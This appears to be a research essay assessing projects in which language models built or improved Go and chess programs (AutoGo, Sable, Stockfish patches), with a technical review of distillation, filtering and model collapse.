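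DeepNash and Ataraxos have never played each other. When Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match, they learned that DeepNash's code no longer works. The two programs' results against older programs are no substitute. Both played the same five bots from a 2012 programming competition, and DeepNash won between 97.9% and 100% of its games against each bot, while Ataraxos won between 97% and 99%. DeepNash did slightly better against all five, yet it lost to most of the top players it faced in 2023, and Ataraxos easily beat the best of them. A match against a weak enough opponent is almost useless for measuring how strong the winner is.

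### Four causes, and which ones come free

Older specialised systems become easier to beat as chips and methods improve, developers publish how they built their systems, and open programs become available as opponents or teachers. A general model starting work today gets most of these advantages without having to create them.

A newer system benefits from faster chips, since a rented GPU runs equally fast whoever wrote the code. How much the chips contribute varies. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Under Moore's law, hardware would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period. Multiplied together, the two gains come to a factor of nearly 500. None of KataGo's 50-fold saving over ELF came from better chips. Ataraxos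 cost about a five-hundredth as much as DeepNash to train and used about a hundredth of the training examples, so cheaper chips and faster code account for the remaining factor of roughly five.

A language model can also use published training methods, since it has probably read them and can usually look them up. People benefit too. Wu released KataGo's code and noted that several people had already used it to train from scratch to strong amateur level within days on single GPUs. Researchers also reuse techniques across games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online strategy game that was trained in seven days on four GPUs and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Training only on the most informative moves, as Ataraxos does, halved the computing needed for each round.

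Open programs are free to use unless somebody withholds them, but building on them can hide some of the computing behind a new system. Leela Zero trained partly on games played by ELF's networks, which probably sped up its learning, and Wu's estimate of the computing it needed leaves out what was used to produce those games. The supply of open programs is still growing. In April 2026, KataGo's volunteer training project announced a very strong new network from the group ZhiziGo, along with the extra data used to train it. Developers can also train a new system by having it play against a frozen copy of such a network, as Wang and colleagues did with their adversaries.

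A general model that applies KataGo's published ownership targets gets a 1.65-fold saving that someone else discovered, so it deserves less credit than a model that finds a new technique that saves as much. Getting a known method to work still deserves some credit. Bugs slowed learning in the first 10% to 15% of Leela Zero's run, and fixing them in KataGo seems to have been worth about as much as any of Wu's techniques.

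### What a win has to improve on

An agent that trains a program in 2026 to beat the 2016 version of AlphaGo repeats what people first did in 2017. Beating a ten-year-old system shows little by itself. It shows more if the training also cost less, needed less human labour or relied less on known methods.

KataGo became stronger than ELF with 12,000 V100-hours of training, which is the compute figure for a new Go system to beat. A lower total on newer chips, such as Jang's preliminary figure of 3,000 GPU-hours for AutoGo, has to be converted to V100-hours before it counts as an improvement.

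Agents may help most by saving labour. KataGo began as one person's project outside work, and *accelerating self play learning in go*, Jane Street's blog post about its first results, dates the start to about a year earlier. An agent that got equally far in a week, with a person checking on it once a day, would have saved a lot of skilled work even if its program contained no new ideas.

Independence is the hardest to establish, because the training data of language models contains many recipes for Go programs. The agent's own account of where an idea came from is not much use. Its developers could search the literature for the technique, then repeat Wu's test by removing it, retraining the program and measuring how much longer it takes to reach the same strength.

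## General models that build game-playing programs

The most direct evidence comes from four projects from 2025 and 2026 in which people had language models build or improve a game-playing program, then tested it against existing ones. The best known is AutoGo. Eric Jang, formerly vice president of AI at the robotics company 1X, directed the work, and Claude wrote the code and ran the experiments. Jang did not know how to play Go when he started and spent part of the first week learning the basics.

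### AutoGo's match against KataGo

On 6 April 2026, AutoGo won 80 of 104 games on the full board against kata1-zhizi-b40c768nbt-fdx6c, the KataGo network from the group ZhiziGo. It did about equally well with both colours, winning 42 of 55 games as Black and 38 of 49 as White. The overall score of 77% corresponds to a lead of

400 × log10(80 / 24) ≈ 209 Elo points

AutoGo clearly won this match, but with only 104 games, the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 85%, or from 140 to 300 points. This interval assumes that the games were independent. Two programs that always play their most visited move can repeat long stretches of a game, in which case the interval should be wider.

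The win is harder to interpret, because Jang names the exact opponent but his description of the project doesn't give the number of simulations per move, the thinking time or the hardware for either side. The public version of AutoGo uses tree search, so the version in the match probably did too. By a rule of thumb from KataGo's developers, each doubling of a program's speed adds roughly 150 to 250 Elo points. AutoGo's whole lead is therefore about what a program would gain from searching twice as much as its opponent.

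Giving both sides the same number of simulations would not make the match perfectly fair either, because a larger network takes longer to run each simulation and so gets more computing time. ZhiziGo's network is large. If AutoGo's is smaller, which seems likely given its budget, a win at equal simulations would be more impressive than a win at equal time.

The opponent was new at the time. KataGo's project announced it on 8 April, two days after the match, so Jang may have had an earlier copy. In July 2026 KataGo's developers released networks based on the transformer, the design behind most language models, and described them as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier ones. Jang had told Dwarkesh in May that he had tried very hard to make transformers beat the older type of network at Go and had failed.

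### What the 3,000 GPU-hours bought

In the interview with Dwarkesh, Jang said the project had a budget of about $10,000 in donated computing. He spent roughly $4,000 on exploratory research and $3,000 on the final run, and used some of the rest to keep AutoGo online. If a GPU-hour cost about a dollar, his preliminary figure of 3,000 GPU-hours covers only the final run, not what he and Claude tried before it.

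AutoGo used 3,000 GPU-hours and KataGo's 2019 run took 12,000, but most or all of the difference may come from better chips. AutoGo trained on RTX 6000 Ada cards and their successors, which on paper do roughly three to four times as much 16-bit arithmetic per hour as KataGo's V100s. At that rate, AutoGo's 3,000 hours would be equivalent to 9,000 to 12,000 V100-hours.

AutoGo's opponent was also a later version of KataGo than the 2019 one. It came from a much longer effort, in which volunteers have generated more than 100 million games since November 2020. Surpassing that network from scratch, with about as much computation as the 2019 run, would be a remarkable gain in efficiency. A simpler explanation is that AutoGo learned from KataGo.

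### Whether AutoGo learned from KataGo

AutoGo's website describes the program as "trained from self-play". But Jang told Dwarkesh that he used best-response training for the version he put online, which means he trained a network to beat a fixed opponent. The opponents were KataGo networks. In an uncut transcript from the Dwarkesh Podcast, he adds that he sometimes trained his network to copy KataGo's winning moves. Both descriptions could be true if he also used self-play, but they give very different impressions of how AutoGo became strong.

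Jang doesn't identify the network that played on 6 April, but it very probably had learned from KataGo. The dates also support this, since the training run that his repository labels as from scratch is dated 26 April, 20 days after the match. When he spoke to Dwarkesh, he was still checking whether he could do without KataGo's help, and according to a note beside the 3,000 GPU-hours, he is rerunning experiments to validate the results. The repository's front page gives no match result for the later run, so it is not established that AutoGo can beat this KataGo network, or any other strong program, after learning from the rules alone.

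Jang acknowledged this advantage to Dwarkesh, saying that being first always takes far more computing than catching up, and that a network trained against KataGo "needs none of the tricks that KataGo needs". In his experience, getting a strong opponent quickly mattered much more than the design of the network. This helps anyone who wants to build a strong Go program with little computing, but AutoGo still relied partly on the computing that went into KataGo.

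Best-response training can also teach the new program to beat one opponent rather than to play well. The adversaries Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won 97% of their games against it but lost to amateurs. AutoGo is probably not that narrow, since copying KataGo's moves would have taught it ordinary good play, and anyone can look for its weaknesses online. A few hundred games against Leela Zero and other programs it never trained on would show whether it plays well in general.

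### What Claude did well and badly

Jang mostly used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and wrote two sets of standing instructions. One had Claude work on its own to improve a number, such as the network's prediction error or the moves played per second. The other was for single experiments. Jang described the plot he wanted and the question it should answer, and Claude ran everything needed, drew the plot and wrote a report with a suggested explanation.

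The models were good at both. Older tuning software tries combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, from a list that a person draws up beforehand. Claude could also rewrite the code. It might find and change a layer of the network that was hardly learning, or add a new way to vary the training data. Jang compares this to a graduate student working persistently to improve a performance metric. He found that it reduced prediction error by quite a lot on a fixed data set with a fixed time budget, though he gives no figure.

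Claude also wrote the software that applies the rules of Go, because an existing library was too slow to use inside the search. Jang considers this a fair test of coding ability because few Go programs besides KataGo are public. That seems overstated, since the code of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo is also public. He also recommends having Claude "run the training loop by hand" and stop to comment when a round is becoming unstable. This caught such problems early.

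Claude was much weaker at deciding what to do next. Jang kept a tree of his experiments, in which each result branched into the follow-up experiments it led to. Sometimes he pursued a track for a few experiments, as he did with relabelling old positions, then decided it probably wasn't worth the effort and switched to another. He found that the models were not very good at picking the next experiment within a track and didn't evaluate whether the track itself made sense. With infrastructure bugs, too, Jang often had to notice that two results were inconsistent and ask about it, and then Claude could find the cause.

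The most serious mistake Jang describes was his own, and he attributes it to misunderstanding the method. For some weeks, AutoGo learned by copying the winner's moves, when it should have learned from what the search recommended at every move. Its score against KataGo rose to about 50% and stayed there, because copying the winner teaches almost nothing when the players are equally strong. Claude had very likely seen the AlphaGo Zero paper in training, but apparently it didn't correct him.

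Researchers constantly have to decide whether a disappointing result comes from a bad idea or bad code. Dwarkesh recalled that the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever attributes part of his success to a strong sense of which ideas ought to work, which lets him keep looking for the bug. Jang had no answer for how to train a model to make this judgment. A good test would be to give an agent the code and results from the weeks when his project was stuck and see whether it finds the error without a hint.

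Jang's account is one person's impression, and he gives no count of how often Claude's suggestions were worse than his. His own choices weren't always good either. He spent time fitting scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with more computing, to data from a system that still had bugs, and struggling with job-scheduling software that he later abandoned for something simpler. His remarks concern models from the first half of 2026. He thought Anthropic's stronger Mythos class, which was not generally available when he did the work, might not have the same weaknesses as those models.

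### Sable, a chess engine built in a week

A smaller chess project has fewer gaps in its reporting. *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) describes a chess engine that took about a week to build. Claude wrote the code, and the training ran on a home PC with one graphics card. Sable used no outside games, no existing weights and, according to Hogarth, no code from other engines.

Sable is built like Stockfish rather than AlphaZero. It searches moves and replies to a certain depth, skipping any line that can't affect the choice because it has already found a better alternative. At the end of each line, a small neural network estimates who is ahead. The network takes 768 numbers as input, one for each combination of 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, and has only about 400,000 weights, so an ordinary processor can run it quickly. Sable was trained through four generations of self-play. In each generation,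 the latest network evaluated positions from new games, and the next network was trained on those evaluations.

Hogarth estimated Sable's strength by playing it against engines from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a long-running volunteer project. Each side had one processor thread, the same amount of memory, and two minutes per game plus one second per move.

| Opponent | CCRL blitz rating | Games | Sable's score | Implied rating for Sable |
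|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inanis 1.6.0 | 3,000 | 100 | 70% | 3,150 |
| Stash v27 | 3,057 | 180 | 76% | 3,260 |
| Stash v30 | 3,166 | 180 | 54% | 3,195 |
| Stash v32 | 3,252 | 180 | 43% | 3,200 |

The average is about 3,200, and the differences between the rows are roughly what chance would produce. However, three of the four opponents are versions of the same engine, Stash, so the estimate is too high if Sable's style happens to work especially well against it.

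Another forum member, Esmeralda Pinto, soon ran a tournament that rated Sable at 3,356. Pinto had set the scale by assigning Stockfish a rating of about 3,800, the middle of a range found with a web search. Pinto said Stockfish's CCRL rating is about 150 points lower and suggested subtracting 150 from every figure, which gives Sable 3,206. This is very close to Hogarth's estimate, but the closeness may be partly chance, since Sable played only 72 games in the tournament and its rating had a margin of error of about 65 points either way.

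The rating gap between two engines on the same list doesn't depend on how somebody set the list's overall level. In Pinto's tournament, Stockfish 18 finished 458 points ahead of Sable, so Sable should score about 7% against it. Hogarth later renamed the engine Onyx, because another engine was already called Sable, and reports that version 2.0 is about 190 points stronger. If all of that gain holds up against other opponents, Onyx is around 3,390 on the CCRL scale and should score about 18% against Stockfish 18. It may not, because gains that developers measure against their own previous version tend to shrink against other engines, and Hogarth's short notice doesn't list the matches behind the figure.

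Older programs are harder to compare. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, when Kasparov was rated about 2,800, so it performed at around 2,850 over six games. That figure comes from human tournament ratings, so it can't be subtracted from 3,200 to measure the gap. Sable is very probably stronger than Deep Blue, but the margin is unknown. AlphaZero never appeared on the engine lists, and its strength in chess is known mainly from its matches against Stockfish. Stockfish 8, its opponent in the 2017 match, is still available, so playing it against Onyx would give an indirect comparison with AlphaZero.

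### Who designed Sable

In the announcement, Hogarth claimed to have designed the approach. When another forum member asked which ideas had come from whom, Hogarth said that most of the technical choices were Claude's, including the board representation, the search techniques and the neural network evaluation. Hogarth gave directions such as "make it stronger" and "make it faster", decided which ideas to pursue, ran the training and judged whether a gain was real or noise. A couple of supposed improvements did no better in testing, so Hogarth dropped them.

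Claude did this in an ordinary chat window, but it could compile the engine and play test games in its own sandbox before handing over the code. Jang knew far more about training neural networks than Hogarth seems to have needed to know. Both still reviewed the results and decided what to do next themselves.

Some other engine programmers were unhappy about the project, and Pinto said that AI makes it possible to steal code and mix it together. Claude's knowledge of chess programming must come largely from what people have published, and null-move pruning and the other techniques Hogarth mentions are standard. Sable's source code is public, so anyone can check whether Claude also reproduced particular passages from another engine.

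### Five hundred patches for Stockfish

Sable had a lot of room to improve with known techniques. Stockfish already contains most of them, and its developers have been testing small changes for years. *ChatGPT usage in computer chess?*, by Matovic, Triller and syzygy, discusses Jost Triller's 2025 attempt to have language models improve Stockfish.

Triller's models proposed code changes, known as patches, and gave their reasoning, some of which he found quite sensible. Python scripts handled the version control and sent the patches to a first round of test games. Triller then submitted the successful ones by hand to Stockfish's official testing site, where volunteers' computers play the games. A patch has to pass a test with fast games there, then another with slower games. By 21 July 2025, three of roughly 500 patches had passed the fast test and none had passed the slow one. The first patch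 to pass the slow test did so in early August.

Stockfish's tests have no fixed length. After each batch of games, the software works out how much more likely the results would be if the patch brought a worthwhile gain than if it brought a negligible one. The patch passes when this ratio reaches about 19 to 1 and fails when it drops to 1 to 19. Triller's patch needed 321,012 games, of which the patched version won 82,891, lost 81,995 and drew 156,126. Its score was therefore

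(82,891 + 156,126 / 2) / 321,012 = 50.14%

By the Elo formula, that is a lead of 0.97 points. The games came in pairs, and the spread of results between pairs gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.5 points. The improvement is almost certainly real, but it may be nearer the lower end of that range, because a test that stops as soon as the evidence is good enough tends to stop when luck has raised the score.

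Triller sent the patch to Stockfish's developers as pull request 6210, but nobody in the discussion mentions whether they merged it.

Srdja Matovic wondered whether three passes in 500 amounted to anything more than trial and error, and pointed out that Stockfish must be some of the most optimised code in existence. Triller replied that people also work by trial and error, "just with a better success ratio". He doesn't give that ratio, so we can't tell how far behind the models were. Sable, a new engine, reached about 3,200 after a week of work, while 500 patches to Stockfish, the best engine, gained it only one point. A language model that knows the published techniques can quickly get an engine most of the way to Stockfish's level, but to go further it needs ideas that Stockfish's developers haven't already tried.

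### Newer models with less supervision

Triller's models date from mid-2025. In Hogarth's thread, Colin Jenkins, another engine programmer, described a test of newer ones. Each model receives the leading chess engine from a growing collection and a short prompt to take the lead by creating a stronger one. It also has a folder of testing tools, which the prompt mentions only as something the model may find useful. When Jenkins wrote, Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that Anthropic had released in June 2026, had written the leading engine.

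Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, ignored the tools. Claude Opus 4.8 ran a sequential test like Stockfish's, played its engine against a series of opponents and updated the documentation. Fable did the same and reported that it had "plenty more in the tank". Jenkins left the prompt vague enough that a model could cheat, but none had done so. Jenkins's overall verdict was "Nothing remarkable yet". The post gives no ratings, so readers can't tell how much each model improved the engine. Jenkins plans to keep running the current models until they stop improving the engine, then see whether new ones can improve it further.

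### How the projects grade

On the four-grade scale, none of these projects gets beyond Grade 2.

| Project | What the model decided | What it started from | What the result beat | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGo | Tuning experiments | Very probably KataGo's play | A KataGo network, with unknown search settings | 1 |
| Sable 1.6 | Most of the method | Published knowledge only | Stash v27 and Inanis 1.6.0 | 2 |
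| Triller's patch | What to change | Stockfish itself | Stockfish without the patch, by 1 point | 2 |
| Jenkins's test | Everything except the goal | The leading engine in the collection | No figures given | 1 |

AutoGo beat a strong opponent, but it falls short of Grade 2 because that grade requires stated conditions, and the unpublished search settings could account for its entire lead. If Jang publishes the settings and they are fair, AutoGo moves up to Grade 2. A successful run from scratch would not be enough for Grade 3, because Jang chose the method and directed the project.

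Triller's patch is the only one of the four results to improve on the best program in its game, and it only just meets the standard for its grade. It is also weak evidence about training, since a patch can change how Stockfish searches without training any network.

Sable comes closest to Grade 3. Claude chose most of the method and had no games or weights from a strong engine to learn from, but it didn't control the project, because Hogarth ran the training and decided which gains were real. An agent seems able to do both jobs. Claude was already launching training runs and reading the results for Jang, and Opus 4.8 chose to run a proper statistical test when Jenkins's prompt only hinted at the tools. An agent with access to Hogarth's PC could probably have produced an engine of about the same strength with only occasional correction. The experiment would take about a week on a home computer.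 In chess, the agent would also need less of the judgement that Jang found missing, because a few hundred test games are enough to show whether a large change helped.

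## Learning from a teacher and when the student surpasses it

AutoGo very probably learned from KataGo's play and then beat a KataGo network. This is surprising because we would expect a copy of a program to be at most as good as the original. Whether a copy can do better matters a great deal for general models that build specialised systems, because learning from an existing player usually takes far less computation than starting from the rules.

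### What the student copies

The standard form of distillation comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). Their student copies the probability the teacher gives to every possible answer, which they call soft targets, and not just the teacher's top choice. A network first computes a score z_i for each answer i and then turns the scores into probabilities:

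q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a temperature, normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, and lowering it concentrates them on the top answer. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photo of a BMW. A network will rarely mistake it for a garbage truck, but it will do so far more often than it mistakes it for a carrot. With invented scores, the probabilities come out like this:

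| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.7% | 69.6% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.25% | 21.0% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.005% | 9.4% |

At a temperature of 1, the two wrong answers, "garbage truck" and "carrot", together get about a quarter of one percent of the probability, so they have almost no effect on training. At a temperature of 5 they get 30%, and the student learns that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, which is information the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain.

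Training reduces the cross-entropy

H = −Σ_i t_i × log s_i

where t_i and s_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for answer i, both at the same high temperature. Like the second term of AlphaGo Zero's loss, which has the same form, H is smallest when the student matches the teacher. If the correct answers are available, Hinton and colleagues add a second cross-entropy for those, at a temperature of 1 and with a lower weight. They also multiply the first one by T², because a higher temperature weakens its effect on the student's weights by about that factor.

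"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) tested this on handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was trained as a student, to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to each digit, it made only 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The teacher's probabilities still indicated how much each of the other digits resembled a 3. After the researchers raised the student's bias for 3, a single number that had been too low, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

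Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues found a similar benefit in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). A small network that learned only Stockfish's best move in each position solved 66% of a set of puzzles, while one that learned Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after every legal move solved 83%. Most of the difference seems to come from the number of labels, since a typical position has one best move but about 30 legal ones.

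### Why plain copying can't beat the teacher

A teacher's answers include its mistakes, and the loss is lowest when the student copies the mistakes too. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turn this into a proof. In their setting, k experts answer questions, and each question goes to an expert picked at random. With unlimited data, the student that minimises the cross-entropy gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities for it. Its expected score R is then an average as well:

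R(student) = (1/k) × [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)]

An average can't be higher than the largest value in it, so the student can't beat the best expert. If there is only one expert, the student equals it.

The proof assumes that the student answers at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. It also assumes that the student trains on the experts' unaided answers, that nobody removes the bad ones, and that the student has no other source of knowledge. Dropping any of these assumptions can let the student outperform the experts.

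### Averaging out errors

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A student that learns from a random mix of their answers, and then answers at random in the same proportions, is also right 70% of the time. If it instead always gives the answer it considers most probable, it is in effect taking a majority vote, which is right whenever at least two advisers are:

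0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

A student that follows the majority vote of three advisers, each right 70% of the time, is right 78.4% of the time if their mistakes are independent. If all three always made the same mistakes, the vote would be right only 70% of the time. If their mistakes were independent but each adviser were right only 40% of the time, the vote would be right about 35% of the time, less often than any single adviser.

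Zhang and colleagues tested this with human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained networks to predict the next move from the written record of a game, without showing them the board or the rules. Each network's training data included only games by players below a rating cap. At a temperature of 0.001, where a network nearly always plays its most probable move, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The network with a cap of 1500 showed no such gain.

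They argue that weak players blunder in different ways, so the blunders cancel out. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but random slips don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Consistent with this, the players' moves in common positions varied less as the cap rose. The benefit came mainly from a few critical positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any expert.

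Voting can work even when each expert is usually wrong, if their wrong answers are scattered. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts, each right about only 20% of a set of fictional facts. A student model trained on everything they wrote got over 80% right, because the errors were spread over many alternatives while the correct answers agreed. Real experts often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also simulated specialists who write mostly about what they know. The student can then do well by following whoever writes most about a subject, even if the errors don't cancel out.

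Hinton and colleagues used averaging to improve a speech recogniser. They trained ten networks of the same design from different random starts and distilled their average into one network of the same size. A single network trained normally classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten together and 60.8% for the distilled network. The design was a slightly outdated version of the one in Android's voice search, so the student beat a specialist of the same size and of a kind in practical use. The practical gain was small, with word errors falling from 10.9% to 10.7%.

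### Searching before copying

Unlike averaging, search can correct mistakes that all the teachers share, as in AlphaGo Zero, where the teacher is the current network plus a tree search. Strong chess programs also learn from labels improved by search. Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's method, and Stockfish's network, as Ruoss and colleagues describe it, learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish that relied on human rules of thumb. An evaluation from a search sums up many later positions, and the new network learns to estimate it without searching. Stockfish then uses the network inside its own search, so the engine as a whole can become stronger than the one that taught it.

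The student on its own is usually weaker than a teacher that searches. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million Lichess games, at 50 milliseconds per move, which gave them 15.3 billion labels. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights on these and let it play without any search. In blitz games on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. A tournament against other programs gave a less flattering result:

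| Program | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's value network alone | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The student is 412 points below its teacher and should score about 9% against it. The rating of 2895 can't be compared with these figures, because humans and programs on Lichess mostly play among themselves and their ratings may have drifted apart. Humans also tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and exploit the student's occasional tactical mistakes. The student sometimes switched between different ways of winning, so when its five best moves all seemed to be winning easily, Stockfish checked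 this and chose among them.

A student that falls short of its teacher can still beat an older program if the teacher is far enough ahead of that program. The transformer is about 300 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero's value network, so it should score about 85% against that network.

### Filtering the teacher's answers

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1%. The network's first answer was correct for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4%. But the network's own probabilities did not reliably identify the correct candidate, and choosing the most probable one gave a correct answer for only 19.2% of matrices.

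A verifier can filter these answers for use as training data. Students trained on the transformer's unfiltered outputs did worse than the transformer, even with more data, but students trained on filtered outputs did better than it. This is a case outside games in which model-generated data produced a narrow model better than an older one. It is weaker evidence than a win over an independent specialist, because the older model generated the data. Ordinary software also computes eigenvalues exactly, so neither network is needed for that task. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset of model-generated data worked better than training on the unverified data, and sometimes better than training on the full human-written set.

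The filter doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a fraction p of the teacher's answers is wrong, and the filter keeps correct answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Of all the answers, (1 − p)φ are then correct and kept, and pψ are wrong and kept. In an idealised case with two possible answers and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that the student learns the right answers if the first quantity is larger, which means

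p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With a filter that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, training can work with a teacher that is wrong up to 75% of the time, compared with 50% without a filter. But a stronger model isn't always a better filter. In a test on news summaries written by the language model Llama-2, selection by the stronger Llama-3 gave worse results than selection by Llama-2 itself.

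Queen, the Princeton chess model that explains its moves, combines a filter with a form of search. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) first paid about $650 for 15,000 explanations from the general model GPT-5.6-Sol. They kept the 8,602 whose recommended move was legal and, according to Stockfish, not a serious mistake. A student trained on these was rated 1782, below Sol's 2071.

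In each of seven more rounds, the current model proposed three moves in a position and explained the position that followed each move. Another language model merged the three explanations into a new explanation of the original position. The researchers discarded the new explanation if Stockfish judged its line of play to be worse than the one the model had first given. The student overtook Sol after two or three rounds and finished with a rating of 2697. Each rating comes from only 32 games and could easily be off by 100 points, so a drop from 2539 to 2434 in the fifth round may be noise, but the final lead of 626 points over Sol is too large to be noise.

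Stockfish checked the moves but not the prose, which improved much less. Sol, acting as the judge, gave Queen 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts and itself 3.61. Sol may favour its own writing, but Bhaskar and colleagues also think invented ideas can pass from one round's explanations into the next.

Queen is still weaker than the Leela network inside it, and the rating of 514 is weak evidence of how much Queen depends on that network. Novaknown presents 514 as Queen's rating without the network, but Bhaskar and colleagues ran this test on the first model in the series, rated 1782. They also report exactly 514 for two other systems, one of which lost all its games, so 514 is probably just the rating their method gives for a score of zero. Their puzzle results are more informative. The first model avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9% of puzzles with the network, and in 9.7%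 when it received a written list of the pieces instead.

When a student trains on filtered data, the filter's errors limit how much the student can improve. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that repeatedly generates data, passes them through an imperfect filter and retrains on what is left. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the filter favours values around 10.5, and the model starts at 8. The early rounds improve the model, but it eventually settles at 10.5. A stricter filter changes only how fast it gets there.

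The rules of Go always identify the winner correctly, so self-play doesn't drift in this way. But Stockfish sometimes makes errors, so a model that relies on it as a filter probably can't become much stronger than it.

### Knowledge the student already has

A student may also have learned something useful before it meets its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how far the student gets from the teacher's level towards the ceiling:

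PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

| Task | PGR with plain training on the teacher's labels |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when the gap in size was small |
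| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

On the language benchmarks, the student did much better with an extra loss term that rewarded confidence in its own answers even when the teacher disagreed. For the largest gap in size between teacher and student, this term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, using a series of models of intermediate size, each teaching the next, also helped. These results are from 2023. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports near-lossless transfer from a method that learns when to trust the weak teacher.

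The student does better because its earlier training has taught it much of what the task requires, and the labels mainly tell it which task to do. With unlimited labels from the teacher, it would learn to copy the teacher's errors too, and the PGR would fall to zero. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this. On the language benchmarks, stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

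A new Go network starts with random weights, so it has no earlier knowledge to draw on. A specialised system can use such knowledge to surpass its teacher only if it starts as a pretrained model, as the language part of Queen did. Even then, the chess results suggest that a very weak teacher helps little.

### When outputs replace real data

Repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered outputs tends to make each generation worse, a problem called model collapse. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). According to the summary in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), models first drift away from the real data and then permanently lose rare events. Suppose a phrase occurs in 1 of every 1,000 examples, and the next generation learns from 1,000 outputs of the current one. The chance that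 none of those outputs contains the phrase is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and a model that has never seen the phrase is unlikely to produce it.

Later work found that much depends on whether developers keep the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on children's stories. When each generation's outputs replaced the earlier data, errors grew. When the researchers kept the original stories and added each generation's outputs, errors stayed level or fell. With image generators, keeping the original data only slowed the decline. In a simplified mathematical model, each generation adds the same amount of error if data are replaced, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, generation n adds 1/n² as much error as the first, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

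According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on accumulated data can avoid collapse and still end up worse than one trained only on real data. How much real data is needed to prevent collapse is also unsettled, but current evidence suggests that a small fixed share is not enough, according to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026).

AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games without collapsing because, in every round, the rules and the search added information that the network alone could not supply.

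### What a weak general model can contribute

General models are still a poor source of move labels. GPT-5.6-Sol's first move was a mistake in 18% of the puzzles that Bhaskar and colleagues gave it, and they had to discard 43% of the explanations it wrote for Queen with less time to reason. Those explanations cost about 4.3 cents each. At that price, the 15.3 billion labels that Ruoss and colleagues used would have cost $665 million. A bare evaluation would cost less than a written explanation, but it would have to be tens of thousands of times cheaper to compete with Stockfish. Stockfish produced the labels in the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor, or about $11,000 at five cents an hour.

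Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether Queen needed Sol. They replaced Sol's explanations with ones that a program assembled from templates, using engine searches and hand-written chess features. This version was stronger at all four stages they compared, starting at 2115 instead of 1782 and reaching 2497 instead of 2346. Here, training examples that a program built from an engine's analysis worked better than a general model's explanations.

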